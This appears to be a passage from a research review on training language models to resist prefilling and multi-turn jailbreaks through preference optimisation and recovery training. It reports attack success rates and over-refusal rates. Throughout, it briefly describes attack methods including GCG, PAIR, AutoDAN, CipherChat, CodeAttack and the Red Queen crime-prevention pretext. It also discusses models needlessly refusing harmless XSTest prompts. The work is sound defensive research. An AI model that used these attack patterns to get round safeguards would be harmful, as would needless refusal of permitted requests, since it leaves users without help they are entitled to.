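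All three training sets used supervised fine-tuning, so this experiment contains no rejected responses. The tests also closely resemble the training examples. On HarmBench prompts, training on interruptions lowered GCG's attack success rate from 34.5 to 2.5 percent, but Lyu and colleagues compared that model only with the original Llama-2, not with the models trained on the other two sets. They did not report over-refusal, though a model that learns to refuse from any starting point could also refuse harmless requests.

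### Incomplete learning

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) offer a third account in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*. They argue that the training signal weakens over the course of a response, partly because early tokens influence everything that follows, so safety training remains incomplete for the later parts. In Llama-3.1-8B, the divergence between the chat and base models fell from about 1.8 at the start of a response to about 0.5 later on.

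They looked for unfinished learning in "base-favoured" tokens, which the base model finds more probable than the chat model does. In harmful contexts they counted about 45 at the first positions and 35 after position 15, compared with 30 and 25 in harmless ones. Most were punctuation, formatting and common words. This measure is hard to interpret. Probabilities add up to 1, so any training that changes a distribution must make some tokens less likely than they were in the base model. An untrained copy of the base model would have no base-favoured tokens, even though it had received no safety training.

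The interventions are more informative. During generation, Bach and colleagues penalised each token that the base model scored higher than the chat model did, in proportion to the gap, which exaggerated whatever safety training had changed. The ASR of a 4-token prefill on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 47.5 to 0.2 percent, with little effect on general benchmarks. This could not have happened if safety training had changed nothing after the fourth token, so the chat model seems to keep a weak tendency to recover after a harmful opening. That is in some tension with Young's prediction that late changes don't help recovery, but the fifth token is still within the harm horizon. A test that applied the penalty only after token 50 would be more decisive.

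They then trained the correction into the models by penalising the 100 tokens the base model most favoured at each position in harmful answers. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) with longer prefills.

| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 23.0% | 0.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90.1% | 14.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 85.9% | 44.3% |
| Qwen-3-8B-Instruct | 96.1% | 16.4% |

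The results show that later tokens can be trained, at least when the loss targets them directly. The results are weaker evidence for the proposed cause. A transformer computes the loss at each position directly from that position's embedding, so distance from the start does not by itself shrink the gradient. Lyu and colleagues' explanation, that later tokens are easier to predict, is more specific and easier to test.

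### How much of an answer the preference data needs

The data may also encourage shallow learning. If the first part of each answer is enough to tell which one is better, a model can learn the preference without using the rest. *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by cutting off the ends of both the chosen and rejected responses and training on what remained. The table gives accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher.

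| Training data | Full answers | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 82.2% | 80.7% | 79.5% | 81.6% | 80.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 74.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% | 73.8% | 67.6% |
| RLHFlow | 67.3% | 66.2% | 64.4% | 59.9% | 60.8% |
| SHP | 79.1% | 80.5% | 78.3% | 77.0% | 75.9% |

People wrote the answers in SHP, so the pattern isn't just a product of how language models write. DPO gave similar results on general helpfulness. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had a length-adjusted win rate of 21.5 percent before training, 24.9 percent after training on full Skywork answers and 25.2 percent after training on only the first half of each answer. Training on only the first quarter gave no gain.

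Qi and colleagues found the same concentration on early tokens outside safety training. On general instructions, the divergence between a DPO model and its reference model was high over the early tokens and then declined. Having the DPO model write only the first part of each response and the reference model write the rest gave a better balance between reward and divergence than blending the two models throughout.

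This evidence concerns much more text than the first few tokens. Forty percent of a 300-token answer is 120 tokens, which is longer than most of the prefills described above. The evidence also shows only that the early part is enough to rank two answers. The experiments did not test prefilling, so a model trained on first halves could score as well on AlpacaEval as one trained on full answers and still be easier to attack at token 200.

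The result probably depends on the kind of rejected answers in the data. If a page of burglary instructions is cut in half, the first half is still obviously harmful. But if an answer opens with a long warning about the law and gives the working method near the end, cutting it in half removes the harm and may leave a good answer labelled as rejected.

### What this implies for rejected answers

None of these experiments varies only the rejected answer, so its effect on the depth of safety training can only be inferred. Unlike fine-tuning on plain refusals, DPO trains the model on positions deep inside a harmful answer, which is where prefilling puts it.

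The size of the push on each token depends on the probability the model assigns to it. For a late token with probability 0.9, the slope from Lyu and colleagues' argument is 0.1. For one with probability 0.2, it is 0.8, eight times as large. A model's own samples consist mostly of high-probability tokens, whereas text from a person or a very different model contains more low-probability ones. An off-policy rejected answer, or one in an unusual style, could therefore change the model's predictions further into the response than an on-policy one.

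That would not necessarily make the model safer. If a token is surprising because of its style, training pushes against the phrasing rather than the harmful content. An unusual style can also make learning stall early, as may have happened with Wang and colleagues' mismatched pairs. A recovery example makes a refusal more likely at that exact point, but an ordinary rejected answer may only shift probability to a different set of instructions. Pairs in which both answers share a harmful opening avoid this last problem.

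How subtle a rejected answer is could also affect how far into a response safety training reaches. If a rejected answer opens like a safe one and becomes harmful only near the end, the model can learn little from the opening and has to tell the two answers apart by their later tokens. In Young's terms, the harm horizon moves later in the response.

No published study appears to have measured how the source or style of rejected answers affects depth. The closest measurement comes from Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*. They trained three models, whose refusal behaviour others had already removed, on pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF with a safe chosen answer and an unsafe rejected one. On 200 rejected answers held out from training, they calculated how much less likely each token had become:

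$$\delta(t) = \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

One experiment compared standard DPO with a curriculum that introduces preference pairs in three stages, from easy to hard, and replaces the reference model with the current model after each stage. Between token positions 20 and 100, the average of $\delta(t)$ was 3.3 for standard DPO and 9.0 for the curriculum. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) under prefilling.

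| Model | Before training | Standard DPO | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 88.2% | 41.6% | 29.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 88.8% | 60.0% | 23.5% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 82.0% | 34.2% | 15.3% |

In Kumar and colleagues' results, the value of 3.3 for standard DPO means that a typical token deep inside a harmful answer had become about 27 times less likely, so DPO clearly affects more than the opening tokens. The rejected answers came from sources other than the model being trained, which fits the idea that off-policy text changes the probabilities of later tokens, though there was no on-policy set for comparison. Prefilling still worked on 34 to 60 percent of prompts, so making the tokens of known harmful answers much less likely is evidently not enough to make a model reliably recover from a harmful opening.

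The curriculum increased total suppression about threefold over the whole measured stretch and 2.7-fold between positions 20 and 100. Since suppression grew by roughly the same factor throughout, the curriculum may not have made safety deeper in the sense of shifting it towards later tokens. One likely reason for the increase is that replacing the reference model resets every pair's margin to zero and restores the pair's full weight in the loss. The rejected answers came from the same dataset in both conditions, so the experiment shows that the training procedure can change how strongly DPO suppresses late tokens, but not how much the text of the rejected answers matters.

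## Pairs that differ after the opening words

Kumar and colleagues' results show that a model can learn to avoid known harmful text and still fail to stop once harmful text has begun. Developers can directly train a model to stop by using pairs in which both answers open with the same harmful text, after which the chosen answer refuses and the rejected answer continues.

### A shared opening cancels out

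The log-ratio of a response is a sum over its tokens. For the token at position $t$ of response $y$, write

$$\ell_t(y) = \log p_t(y) - \log q_t(y)$$

Here $p_t(y)$ is the probability that the model in training gives the token, and $q_t(y)$ is the reference model's. Both depend only on the prompt, the token itself and the tokens before it. If the two answers share their first $n$ tokens, their first $n$ terms are identical and disappear from the margin:

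$$m = \beta\left(\sum_{t>n} \ell_t(y_c) - \sum_{t>n} \ell_t(y_r)\right)$$

Suppose the chosen and rejected answers start with the same 20 tokens of instructions for forcing the neighbour's lock. Training changes the log-probability of that opening by −6, the rest of the chosen answer by +2 and the rest of the rejected answer by −38. The full log-ratios are then −4 and −44, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 4. If the opening's log-probability changed by +6 instead, the log-ratios would be 8 and −32, but the margin would still be 4, because the opening's contribution cancels and the loss depends only on the log-probabilities of tokens from the 21st onwards.

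The pair therefore has the same loss as one in which the opening is part of the prompt. A prefilling attack likewise makes the model continue from an opening it has been given. Such a pair does not directly discourage the opening itself, so developers still need ordinary pairs for that. Identical text after the split does not cancel, because the tokens before it differ, which is why shared endings could still cause problems in the sentiment experiment on gradient entanglement.

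Suppose a pair differs at the first word, "Sorry" against "Sure", and training raises the probability of "Sorry" from 0.2 to 0.8 and lowers that of "Sure" from 0.8 to 0.05. With $\beta = 1$, the first word alone gives a margin of $\log 4 + \log 16 \approx 4.2$, and the pair's weight drops from 0.5 to about 0.015 even if nothing later in the answers has changed. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same change leaves the weight at 0.40, so training still strongly affects later tokens. If the two answers share their first 20 tokens, the first word can't reduce the weight at any value of $\beta$.

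The cancellation is exact for DPO but not for every related loss. SimPO divides each answer's log-probability by its length, so if the chosen answer has 60 tokens and the rejected one 300, the shared opening keeps a coefficient of $\beta(1/60 - 1/300)$. This is positive, so training makes the harmful opening more likely. A supervised fine-tuning term on the whole chosen answer, one of Razin and colleagues' remedies for displacement, would also make the opening more likely unless developers excluded the opening from that term.

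### Ranking early correction above late correction

Xu, Cai and colleagues (2024) built a large dataset of this kind, C2-Syn, in *Course-Correction*. They took 50,000 harmful requests and answers from PKU-SafeRLHF and cut each answer at punctuation marks about one, two, three and four fifths of the way through. After each cut they added a phrase such as "However, I cannot provide" and had Llama2-Chat 7B continue. Three of the paper's authors checked 200 of the results and judged 98 percent to be effective corrections.

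With a fully safe answer and the original harmful one, each request has six answers, which the researchers ranked by how early the harm stops. Every combination of two answers makes a pair, so there are 15 pairs per request and 750,000 in all. The construction determines where the answers in each pair part:

| Where the answers part | Pairs per request | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
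| At the start | 5 | Fully safe | Any of the others |
| After about one fifth | 4 | Corrects itself here | Corrects itself later or never |
| After about two fifths | 3 | Corrects itself here | Corrects itself later or never |
| After about three fifths | 2 | Corrects itself here | Corrects itself later or never |
| After about four fifths | 1 | Corrects itself here | Never corrects itself |

Two thirds of the pairs thus train the model from partway through a harmful answer. But the ranking both rewards and penalizes late recovery. The answer that corrects itself four fifths of the way through is the chosen response in one pair and the rejected response in four, and those four pairs lower the probability of its correction as well as of the harmful text before it.

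Xu and colleagues trained Llama2-Chat 7B and Qwen2 7B on the pairs using DPO with $\beta = 1$. To measure recovery, they prefilled 10 to 80 tokens of a harmful answer, sampled 20 continuations of up to 32 tokens, and had GPT-4o check each for a correction. They also tested the models against GCG and three other attacks: PAIR, in which another model keeps rewording the request; AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreak prompts; and CipherChat, which encrypts the conversation.

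| Measure | Llama2-Chat, before | After | Qwen2, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations with a correction | 61.6% | 83.5% | 85.5% | 86.9% |
| ASR, GCG | 71.0% | 38.6% | 66.7% | 46.0% |
| ASR, PAIR | 10% | 8% | 26% | 25% |
| ASR, AutoDAN | 54% | 52% | 98% | 97% |
| ASR, CipherChat | 75% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 42.9 | 43.6 | 70.3 | 70.3 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 23.0 | 21.8 | 74.1 | 73.5 |
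| Conversation (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 6.27 | 6.93 | 8.41 | 7.95 |

The clearest gain is against GCG, which works by getting the model to start agreeing. The PAIR and AutoDAN attacks, which disguise the request, worked almost as well as before. The CipherChat figures are all multiples of 25 percent, which suggests that Xu and colleagues used very few test prompts. General ability held up well. They put the decline at under 1 percent, but Qwen2's conversation score fell by about 5 percent. They did not test over-refusal.

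Late recovery improved despite the mixed signal. In Llama2-Chat, words such as "sorry" and "however" became more likely straight after a harmful opening, especially one longer than 30 tokens. This result comes from only 20 prompts, and such words are weak evidence of a real refusal.

The study didn't train a model on only the pairs that differ from the start, so it can't show that the shared openings produced the gains. *ERPO* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2025) later included C2-Syn as a baseline for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and it did little to protect the model against prefilling. Prefilling succeeded on 61.9 percent of AdvBench prompts before training, 59.6 percent with C2-Syn and 59.2 percent with ordinary DPO. A backtracking method, which trains the model to produce a special token that discards what it has just written, reduced this to 0.4 percent.

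The same model had produced a correction in 96 percent of continuations on Xu and colleagues' own test. The two tests use different prompts and judges, and a correction is a looser standard than a failed attack because some models finish the harmful instructions and then add a warning. In one example, Llama2-Chat describes siphoning petrol and then points out that stealing it is illegal.

### Separating recovery from suppression

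Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that DPO ties together two jobs that training should handle separately. Because one weight governs the whole pair, DPO stops raising the probability of a refusal once the refusal is comfortably ahead of the harmful answer. It also does nothing to hold down responses outside the data. Their alternative, DOOR, adds a separate loss for each job:

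$$L = -\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k}) \;-\; \frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(h \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(h \mid x)}\right)$$

The first term is the recovery loss from the previous section, for a refusal $r$ that follows part of a harmful answer $h$. The second, called negative preference optimization (NPO), makes the whole harmful answer less likely. In the loss's gradient, the refusal has a constant weight of 1. The harmful answer's weight starts at 1 and shrinks as that answer becomes less likely, regardless of how well the model has learned to refuse. With $\beta = 0.5$, the researchers' setting, the weight falls to about 0.013 once the harmful answer is 22,000 times less likely than at the start.

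A weighted version, W-DOOR, puts more emphasis on the refusal tokens that matter most. The weight on each token is

$$w_t = \left(\frac{\pi^*(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(r_t \mid x, r_{<t})}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

where $\pi^*$ is a model already trained with DPO. With $\tau = 5$, a token that this model finds 32 times more likely than the reference model does gets double weight. After a harmful opening, words such as "cannot" tend to get high weights.

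The training data included 400 harmful prompts. A jailbroken copy of each model generated the harmful answers and the original model generated the refusals, so both responses in a pair came from nearly the same model. The training data also included ordinary answers to 400 harmless instructions. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-It.

| Training | Llama, prefilling | Llama, GCG | Gemma, prefilling | Gemma, GCG |
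|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7% | 30.7% | 34.6% | 19.0% |
| DPO | 21.0% | 13.3% | 6.0% | 14.8% |
| Recovery only | 7.1% | 14.3% | 1.0% | 15.6% |
| Recovery and suppression (DOOR) | 5.5% | 9.3% | 0.9% | 10.6% |
| DOOR with token weights | 3.4% | 9.3% | 0.5% | 10.3% |

Comparing the third and fourth rows isolates the effect of training the model against the harmful text. Under prefilling, this adds almost nothing, since recovery training accounts for nearly all of the improvement. Against GCG, it lowers ASR by a further 5 points in both models, which in Gemma is more than recovery training achieved alone. The GCG strings were optimised against the original models and then reused, so an attacker who optimised them against the trained models would probably succeed more often.

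Zhao, Cai and colleagues also tried putting harmful openings before the answers in DPO training. If the rejected answer continues from the opening, the cancellation makes this equivalent to a pair with a shared opening. Adding the openings made DPO more resistant to prefilling, but helped less than it did in supervised fine-tuning. Likelihood displacement may explain the smaller benefit. After a harmful opening, where the model needs to recover, the DPO model gave refusal tokens an even lower probability than the original model did.

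### Harmful text as context only

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, use harmful answers without ever treating them as rejected responses. Their method, Decoupled Refusal Training, has two parts:

$$L = -\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{<k}) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{|h|} \log \pi_\theta(\text{"sorry"} \mid x, h_{<t})$$

The first part is again recovery training with an opening of random length. The second trains the model to predict "sorry" at every position in the harmful answer, so a 200-token answer provides 200 positions at which the model is trained to stop. The loss never directly raises or lowers the probability of the harmful tokens, but making "sorry" more likely at a position leaves less probability for every other token.

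The researchers trained the base version of Llama-3-70B on 3,000 harmful prompts and 60,000 general examples, then judged the attack results by hand. The attacks included CompletingAttack, which removes the formatting that marks a conversation so that the model continues the text, and CodeAttack, which hides the request in a programming task.

| Training | CompletingAttack | CodeAttack | AutoDAN | PAIR |
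|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain refusals, 3,000 examples | 90.5% | 87.5% | 80% | 80% |
| Refusals after harmful openings, 3,000 examples | 25.0% | 88.0% | 36% | 78% |
| "Sorry" at every position | 5.0% | 28.0% | 12% | 36% |
| Both parts | 4.0% | 21.5% | 2% | 24% |
| DPO on the same safety data | 85.0% | 87.5% | 64% | 72% |

The first two rows use the same number of examples, so they are the cleanest comparison here. Training with harmful openings cut the success of CompletingAttack by more than 65 points but had no effect on CodeAttack. Training the model to switch to a refusal at every position helped against both. On one set of jailbreak prompts, the full method blocked 79 of the 82 attacks that had succeeded against a model trained on plain refusals. In 41 of the blocked attacks, the model began a harmful answer and then stopped.

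### Rejecting late harm or practising recovery

Most of the evidence favours recovery training. Harmful answers barely helped as rejected responses in Yuan, Jiao and colleagues' DPO run, but the same answers helped a great deal when the model was trained to recover from them. In the dual-objective experiments, recovery training provided nearly all of the added protection against prefilling, and models trained with NPO alone remained about as vulnerable to it as DPO models.

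Suppression still has some value. It improved resistance to GCG in both models, and it can reduce the likelihood of a harmful answer that the model might otherwise write in full. It also complements recovery, because training the model to refuse at token 50 does not make the first 49 tokens less likely.

The DPO comparison is not decisive. Yuan, Jiao and colleagues' method trains the model to say "sorry" at every token of a harmful answer, which gives it far more practice at recovering than DPO gets from the same answers. They also did not test DPO on pairs with a shared opening, where the chosen response itself teaches recovery. A direct test would keep the openings and refusals fixed and train with and without the rejected continuation. Until someone runs that test, the safest reading of these results is that a shared-opening pair helps mainly through its chosen response. Adding a supervised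 term on the refusal alone would protect the refusal from displacement without teaching the model to write the harmful opening.

### Pairs built on reasoning steps

Reasoning models can reason towards a harmful answer and then correct themselves, which provides natural places to split a pair. Feng and colleagues' method ranks three responses to a harmful request, from best to worst: correct safety reasoning, wrong reasoning that is then corrected, and wrong reasoning that leads to a harmful answer. When the lower two contain the same wrong reasoning, they share an opening, as the corrected and uncorrected answers in C2-Syn do.

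Before preference training, Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the models to reason correctly even when part of a harmful answer came first. For Llama-3-8B, prefilling attacks succeeded on 68.8 percent of HarmBench prompts after ordinary fine-tuning, 18.8 percent after this recovery fine-tuning and 3.8 percent after the preference stage. For the instruct model, the preference stage lowered the rate only from 8.8 to 7.5 percent. Most of the gain again comes from training the models to recover. The preference stage mixed several kinds of pairs, so its contribution can't be credited to the shared openings. GPT-4o wrote the correct reasoning and DeepSeek-V3 wrote the wrong reasoning, so the models could also have learned the difference in style.

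*ARMOR* (2025) compares responses at a finer scale, by individual reasoning steps. Its models analyse a request in a fixed order, identifying any jailbreak strategy, then the user's real intent, then whether answering is safe. The method samples alternatives for each step from a tree, has GPT-4o score them against known correct answers, and pairs those whose scores differ enough. Alternatives that branch from the same point share all the earlier steps, so the loss acts only on the new step and what follows it. The model can therefore learn which step was wrong, which is unclear from a pair of complete responses.

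Because of this cancellation, DPO does nothing to discourage unsafe reasoning when both responses contain the same reasoning and differ only in their final answers. In *Beyond Safe Answers*, Yun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) found unsafe reasoning followed by a safe answer in 25.2 percent of one DeepSeek model's responses to StrongREJECT prompts, and safe reasoning followed by an unsafe answer in 1.3 percent.

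Their method samples five responses to each prompt instead of replacing individual steps. GPT-4o-mini scores the reasoning and the answer in each response separately from 1 to 5, and the method trains the model towards a target distribution over the five responses for each part. The target is proportional to $e^{\text{score}/0.25}$, so a response that scores one point higher gets about 55 times the weight. This is close to picking the best response and rejecting the others.

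Training both the reasoning and the answer cut the success rate of prefilling against the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 91.7 percent to 1.7 percent. Without the separate loss on reasoning, the rate was 57.0 percent. The reasoning comes first and is much longer than the answer, so a loss that concentrates on the answer leaves most of the response open to attack. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) similarly has a judge score the two parts separately. It reports that nearly all the extra computing time goes into building the data, and that training takes about as long as ordinary DPO.

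### Over-refusal, false corrections and unnatural openings

Training a model to refuse at any point in a response may also make it refuse harmless requests. Decoupled Refusal Training raised needless refusals on XSTest from 18.8 to 64.0 percent in Llama-3-70B, even though the model's average score on general benchmarks barely changed. In the 2025 conference version, adding 200 XSTest prompts to the training data brought the rate back down to 18.0 percent but raised average ASR from 8.8 to 13.2 percent. The test used the remaining XSTest prompts, so the improvement is probably smaller on harmless requests unlike those in XSTest.

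Token weighting had a milder side effect. Llama refused 44.0 percent of XSTest prompts after W-DOOR training, compared with 40.7 percent after DOOR and 40.9 percent for the original model. The absolute rates are doubtful because the paper describes a test on 350 safe prompts, and XSTest has only 250. Yun and colleagues kept their models close to the reference model on harmless prompts to limit over-refusal. The smaller DeepSeek model answered 74.4 percent of XSTest's harmless prompts with this constraint, 37.2 percent without it, and 95.6 percent before training.

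Zhao, Cai and colleagues suspect that some openings in their data were too short to contain anything harmful. If a harmful answer begins "To open a lock, you first need", cutting it there and adding a refusal trains the model to break off a harmless sentence. Someone with a legitimate question about locks could then get half an answer followed by a refusal. Cutting only after the first clearly harmful detail would help, though a person or a model would have to find that point.

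Pairs built on harmless requests can train a model not to interrupt a safe answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a backtracking method in which the preferred response corrects itself after unsafe text but answers a harmless request without interruption. For example, if a user asks how to get into their own shed, both responses would begin with the same advice, but the chosen one would finish it while the rejected one would break off with a needless refusal.

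The source of the opening matters too. C2-Syn's harmful openings come from PKU-SafeRLHF, so Llama2-Chat and Qwen2 practised recovering from text they might never write. The openings cancel out in DPO, so the models don't learn to imitate them, but recovery from another model's phrasing may not carry over to their own. The fall in GCG's success against Qwen2 suggests that some of it does carry over. Zhao, Cai and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of the same model, which makes the openings closer to those of a real failure. Even then, Lyu and colleagues found that models trained only on harmful openings can remain vulnerable when harmful text interrupts a refusal.

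*Any-Depth Alignment* requires no retraining. While the model is writing, the method reinserts the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's reply, which often causes the model to refuse. This uses the refusal behavior that shallow training has already created, but it protects only systems whose operators control how the text is generated.

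## Single-turn and multi-turn rejected responses

In a multi-turn pair, the chosen and rejected responses are two possible next replies to the same conversation. The prompt is the history $h$, which contains all the user's messages so far and the model's earlier replies, and the DPO loss is the same as before, with $h$ in place of $x$. As with a shared opening, the loss doesn't directly make the earlier replies more or less likely. To discourage an earlier reply, a developer has to make it the rejected response in a separate pair.

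### Rejecting the last reply or an earlier one

Suppose a user asks how padlocks work, then which cheap ones are easiest to open and why. The model names a common design and describes its weakness in detail. The user then mentions that the neighbour's shed has that kind of lock, and finally asks how to open it before the neighbour gets home.

The obvious preference pair uses the whole conversation as its history, with a refusal as the chosen reply and the instructions as the rejected one. A developer could also build a pair after the second message, rejecting the detailed description and preferring a reply that recommends stronger locks. This could steer the conversation away from harm before the final request. But the description is harmless on its own, and someone shopping for a padlock might want it. Whether to reject it depends on what comes later, so developers need a way to estimate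 how likely a conversation is to become harmful.

### Finding the risky turns

*MUSE*, a 2025 framework separate from the judge comparison of the same name, uses both kinds of pair. An attacking model searches a tree of possible conversations, with harmful questions from BeaverTails as its goals. When an attack succeeds, the harmful final reply becomes a rejected response. An earlier turn counts as high-risk if attacks succeed in a large enough share of the conversations that pass through it, and the reply at that turn is also rejected. The stated threshold is 5, but a share can't exceed 1, so the actual cutoff is unclear. The model that gave the rejected replies then writes a safer version of each as the chosen response.

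The conversations came from Llama-3-8B, and the researchers trained it and two other models on them. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench questions for three multi-turn attacks, the last of which is the framework's own.

| Model | Training | Chain of Attack | ActorAttack | MUSE's attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 11.0% | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 1.0% | 4.0% | 3.5% |
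| Llama-3-8B | MUSE pairs | 0.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | None | 11.0% | 13.0% | 44.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | DPO | 3.5% | 4.5% | 7.0% |
| Llama-3-70B | MUSE pairs | 3.0% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 39.0% | 57.0% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO | 20.0% | 38.5% | 54.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MUSE pairs | 16.5% | 14.5% | 47.5% |

On the Llama models, training on MUSE's pairs beats ordinary DPO by at most 3 points. The only large gain is against ActorAttack on Qwen. Rejecting earlier replies may explain that gain, but the paper doesn't describe the data for the DPO baseline, and its only ablation removes parts of the attack. Without a version trained on final replies alone, we can't tell what the intermediate pairs added.

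The pairs also helped against single-turn attacks, although the training data included none. The ASR of harmful requests translated into other languages fell from 80.0 to 42.5 percent on Llama-3-8B but stayed at about 75 percent on Qwen.

### Scoring a reply by how the conversation ends

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, judge an intermediate reply by its consequences. The model gives two replies, $r$ and $r'$, to the same history. Each version of the conversation then continues separately against an attacking model, for up to five turns in all, and a reward model scores the two endings for safety and helpfulness. The loss is

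$$L = \left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(r \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r \mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(r' \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r' \mid h)}\right] - (R - R')\right)^2$$

where $R$ and $R'$ are the scores of the endings and $\eta$ is a constant. DPO always gains from pushing the two replies further apart, but this loss reaches its minimum when the gap in log-ratios matches the gap in scores. If both conversations end equally well, it pulls the log-ratios together. An innocent-looking reply therefore meets strong pressure only if its conversation ended much worse. The drawback is noise, since one sampled ending stands in for everything that could have followed. A sensible reply can lose because the model made an unrelated mistake two turns later.

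After three rounds of training on harmful and harmless prompts, the attack success rate on Zephyr-7B fell from 43.5 to 12.5 percent for ActorAttack and from 57.5 to 19.5 percent for Red Queen, although neither attack was used in training. Harmful answers to BeaverTails' single-turn questions fell from 24.5 to 11.5 percent. The effect on over-refusal is unclear because the main results table shows XSTest refusals falling from 28.3 to 23.1 percent, while the text reports an increase of 5.62 percent.

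Guo and colleagues argue that training only on the last turn generalises poorly because the model is never trained on the earlier situations that lead to harm. But they compare the two approaches only on compute. Their method processed about 20 percent more tokens in total, mostly to generate the endings.

### The same conversations, different methods

*ShallowDefend* provides a better test of intermediate rejection because it compares several methods on the same training conversations. Its own method uses reinforcement learning without rejected responses and rewards only the final turn, either for a safe reply or for the correct decision to comply or refuse. The table gives the average share of safe outcomes on five multi-turn benchmarks and the share of harmless XSTest prompts refused.

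| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, safe | Llama-3.1-8B, over-refusal | Qwen3-8B, safe | Qwen3-8B, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9% | 10.0% | 46.1% | 7.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.9% | 14.0% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
| DPO | 69.4% | 10.4% | 80.2% | 26.0% |
| MTSA | 69.2% | 10.8% | 84.8% | 38.4% |
| MUSE pairs | 67.2% | 8.4% | 85.7% | 20.4% |
| ShallowDefend, rewarded for its decision | 90.4% | 20.4% | 93.4% | 26.4% |

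The two methods that train on intermediate turns both beat DPO by about 5 points on Qwen, but neither did better than DPO on Llama. On Qwen, MTSA also refused far more harmless prompts. Any advantage from rejecting earlier replies therefore seems to depend on the model and the settings.

The MUSE method's results depended heavily on its settings. With its default data, in which only 32 percent of the chosen replies were refusals, it left Qwen about as unsafe as before. The figures in the table come from a second set of pairs, in which 89 percent of the chosen replies were refusals. The rejected replies may have changed too, but the simplest explanation is that the first set contained few examples of how to refuse.

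MTSA failed at first for a different reason. The researchers had rescaled the reward scores, which reduced the loss's target gap between the two log-ratios from about 350 to about 1. The model reached that smaller gap without changing its behaviour.

In another experiment, researchers spread ShallowDefend's reward equally across every turn of the conversation, and the model became less safe and refused less. Most early turns in an attack are easy and harmless, so rewarding them mainly encourages compliance. The experiment used reinforcement learning, but the same could happen with preference pairs if a developer doesn't pick out the risky turns.

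### What the harmful replies added

In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared training with and without rejected responses, starting from SafeMTData, a set of 1,680 safe multi-turn conversations. They used its refusals for supervised fine-tuning. For DPO, they kept refusals as the chosen responses and added a harmful reply to each harmful request as the rejected response.

They also tested methods that act on the harmful replies in other ways. Gradient ascent directly makes those replies less likely. Circuit breaking changes the model's hidden embeddings of harmful conversations so that it can't continue those conversations coherently. X-Boundary does the same and pushes the embeddings of refusals away from those of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

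Each ASR below is an average over three multi-turn attacks, and each over-refusal figure is an average over four sets of harmless prompts.

| Training | Llama-3-8B, ASR | Llama-3-8B, over-refusal | Qwen2.5-7B, ASR | Qwen2.5-7B, over-refusal | Mistral-7B, ASR | Mistral-7B, over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2% | 9.4% | 59.2% | 8.2% | 53.2% | 12.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 9.3% | 37.2% | 15.0% | 46.7% | 25.8% | 45.9% |
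| DPO | 12.2% | 26.7% | 24.7% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 30.5% |
| Gradient ascent | 17.3% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 70.4% | 14.3% | 49.0% |
| Circuit breaking | 9.0% | 34.8% | 11.0% | 31.1% | 12.8% | 45.6% |
| X-Boundary | 9.2% | 14.8% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 14.5% | 19.8% |

Compared with supervised fine-tuning, DPO cut over-refusal by 10 to 24 points but left the attack success rate 3 to 10 points higher. The harmful replies may have given the model something more specific to avoid than the request itself. But the two methods also use different losses, and DPO's training signal weakens once the model separates the two replies, while supervised fine-tuning keeps making refusals more likely.

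X-Boundary came within 3 points of circuit breaking's attack success rate with less than half the over-refusal. Its training data includes harmless questions close to harmful ones, which may partly explain the lower over-refusal. The side effects were larger on ShallowDefend's conversations, where X-Boundary raised XSTest refusals from 10.0 to 16.8 percent on Llama and from 7.2 to 18.8 percent on Qwen3.

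### Better replies or just wider coverage?

Multi-turn data changes the prompts and context as well as the rejected reply, so a model may improve simply because it has seen more of the situations that attackers create. In the *Red Queen* attack (Jiang, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), for example, the user claims that a friend or relative is planning a crime and asks what the plan might look like, supposedly to help stop it. DPO on multi-turn pairs reduced the attack's success rate to below 1 percent, but a model could achieve this by learning to recognise the story, whatever the rejected replies contained.

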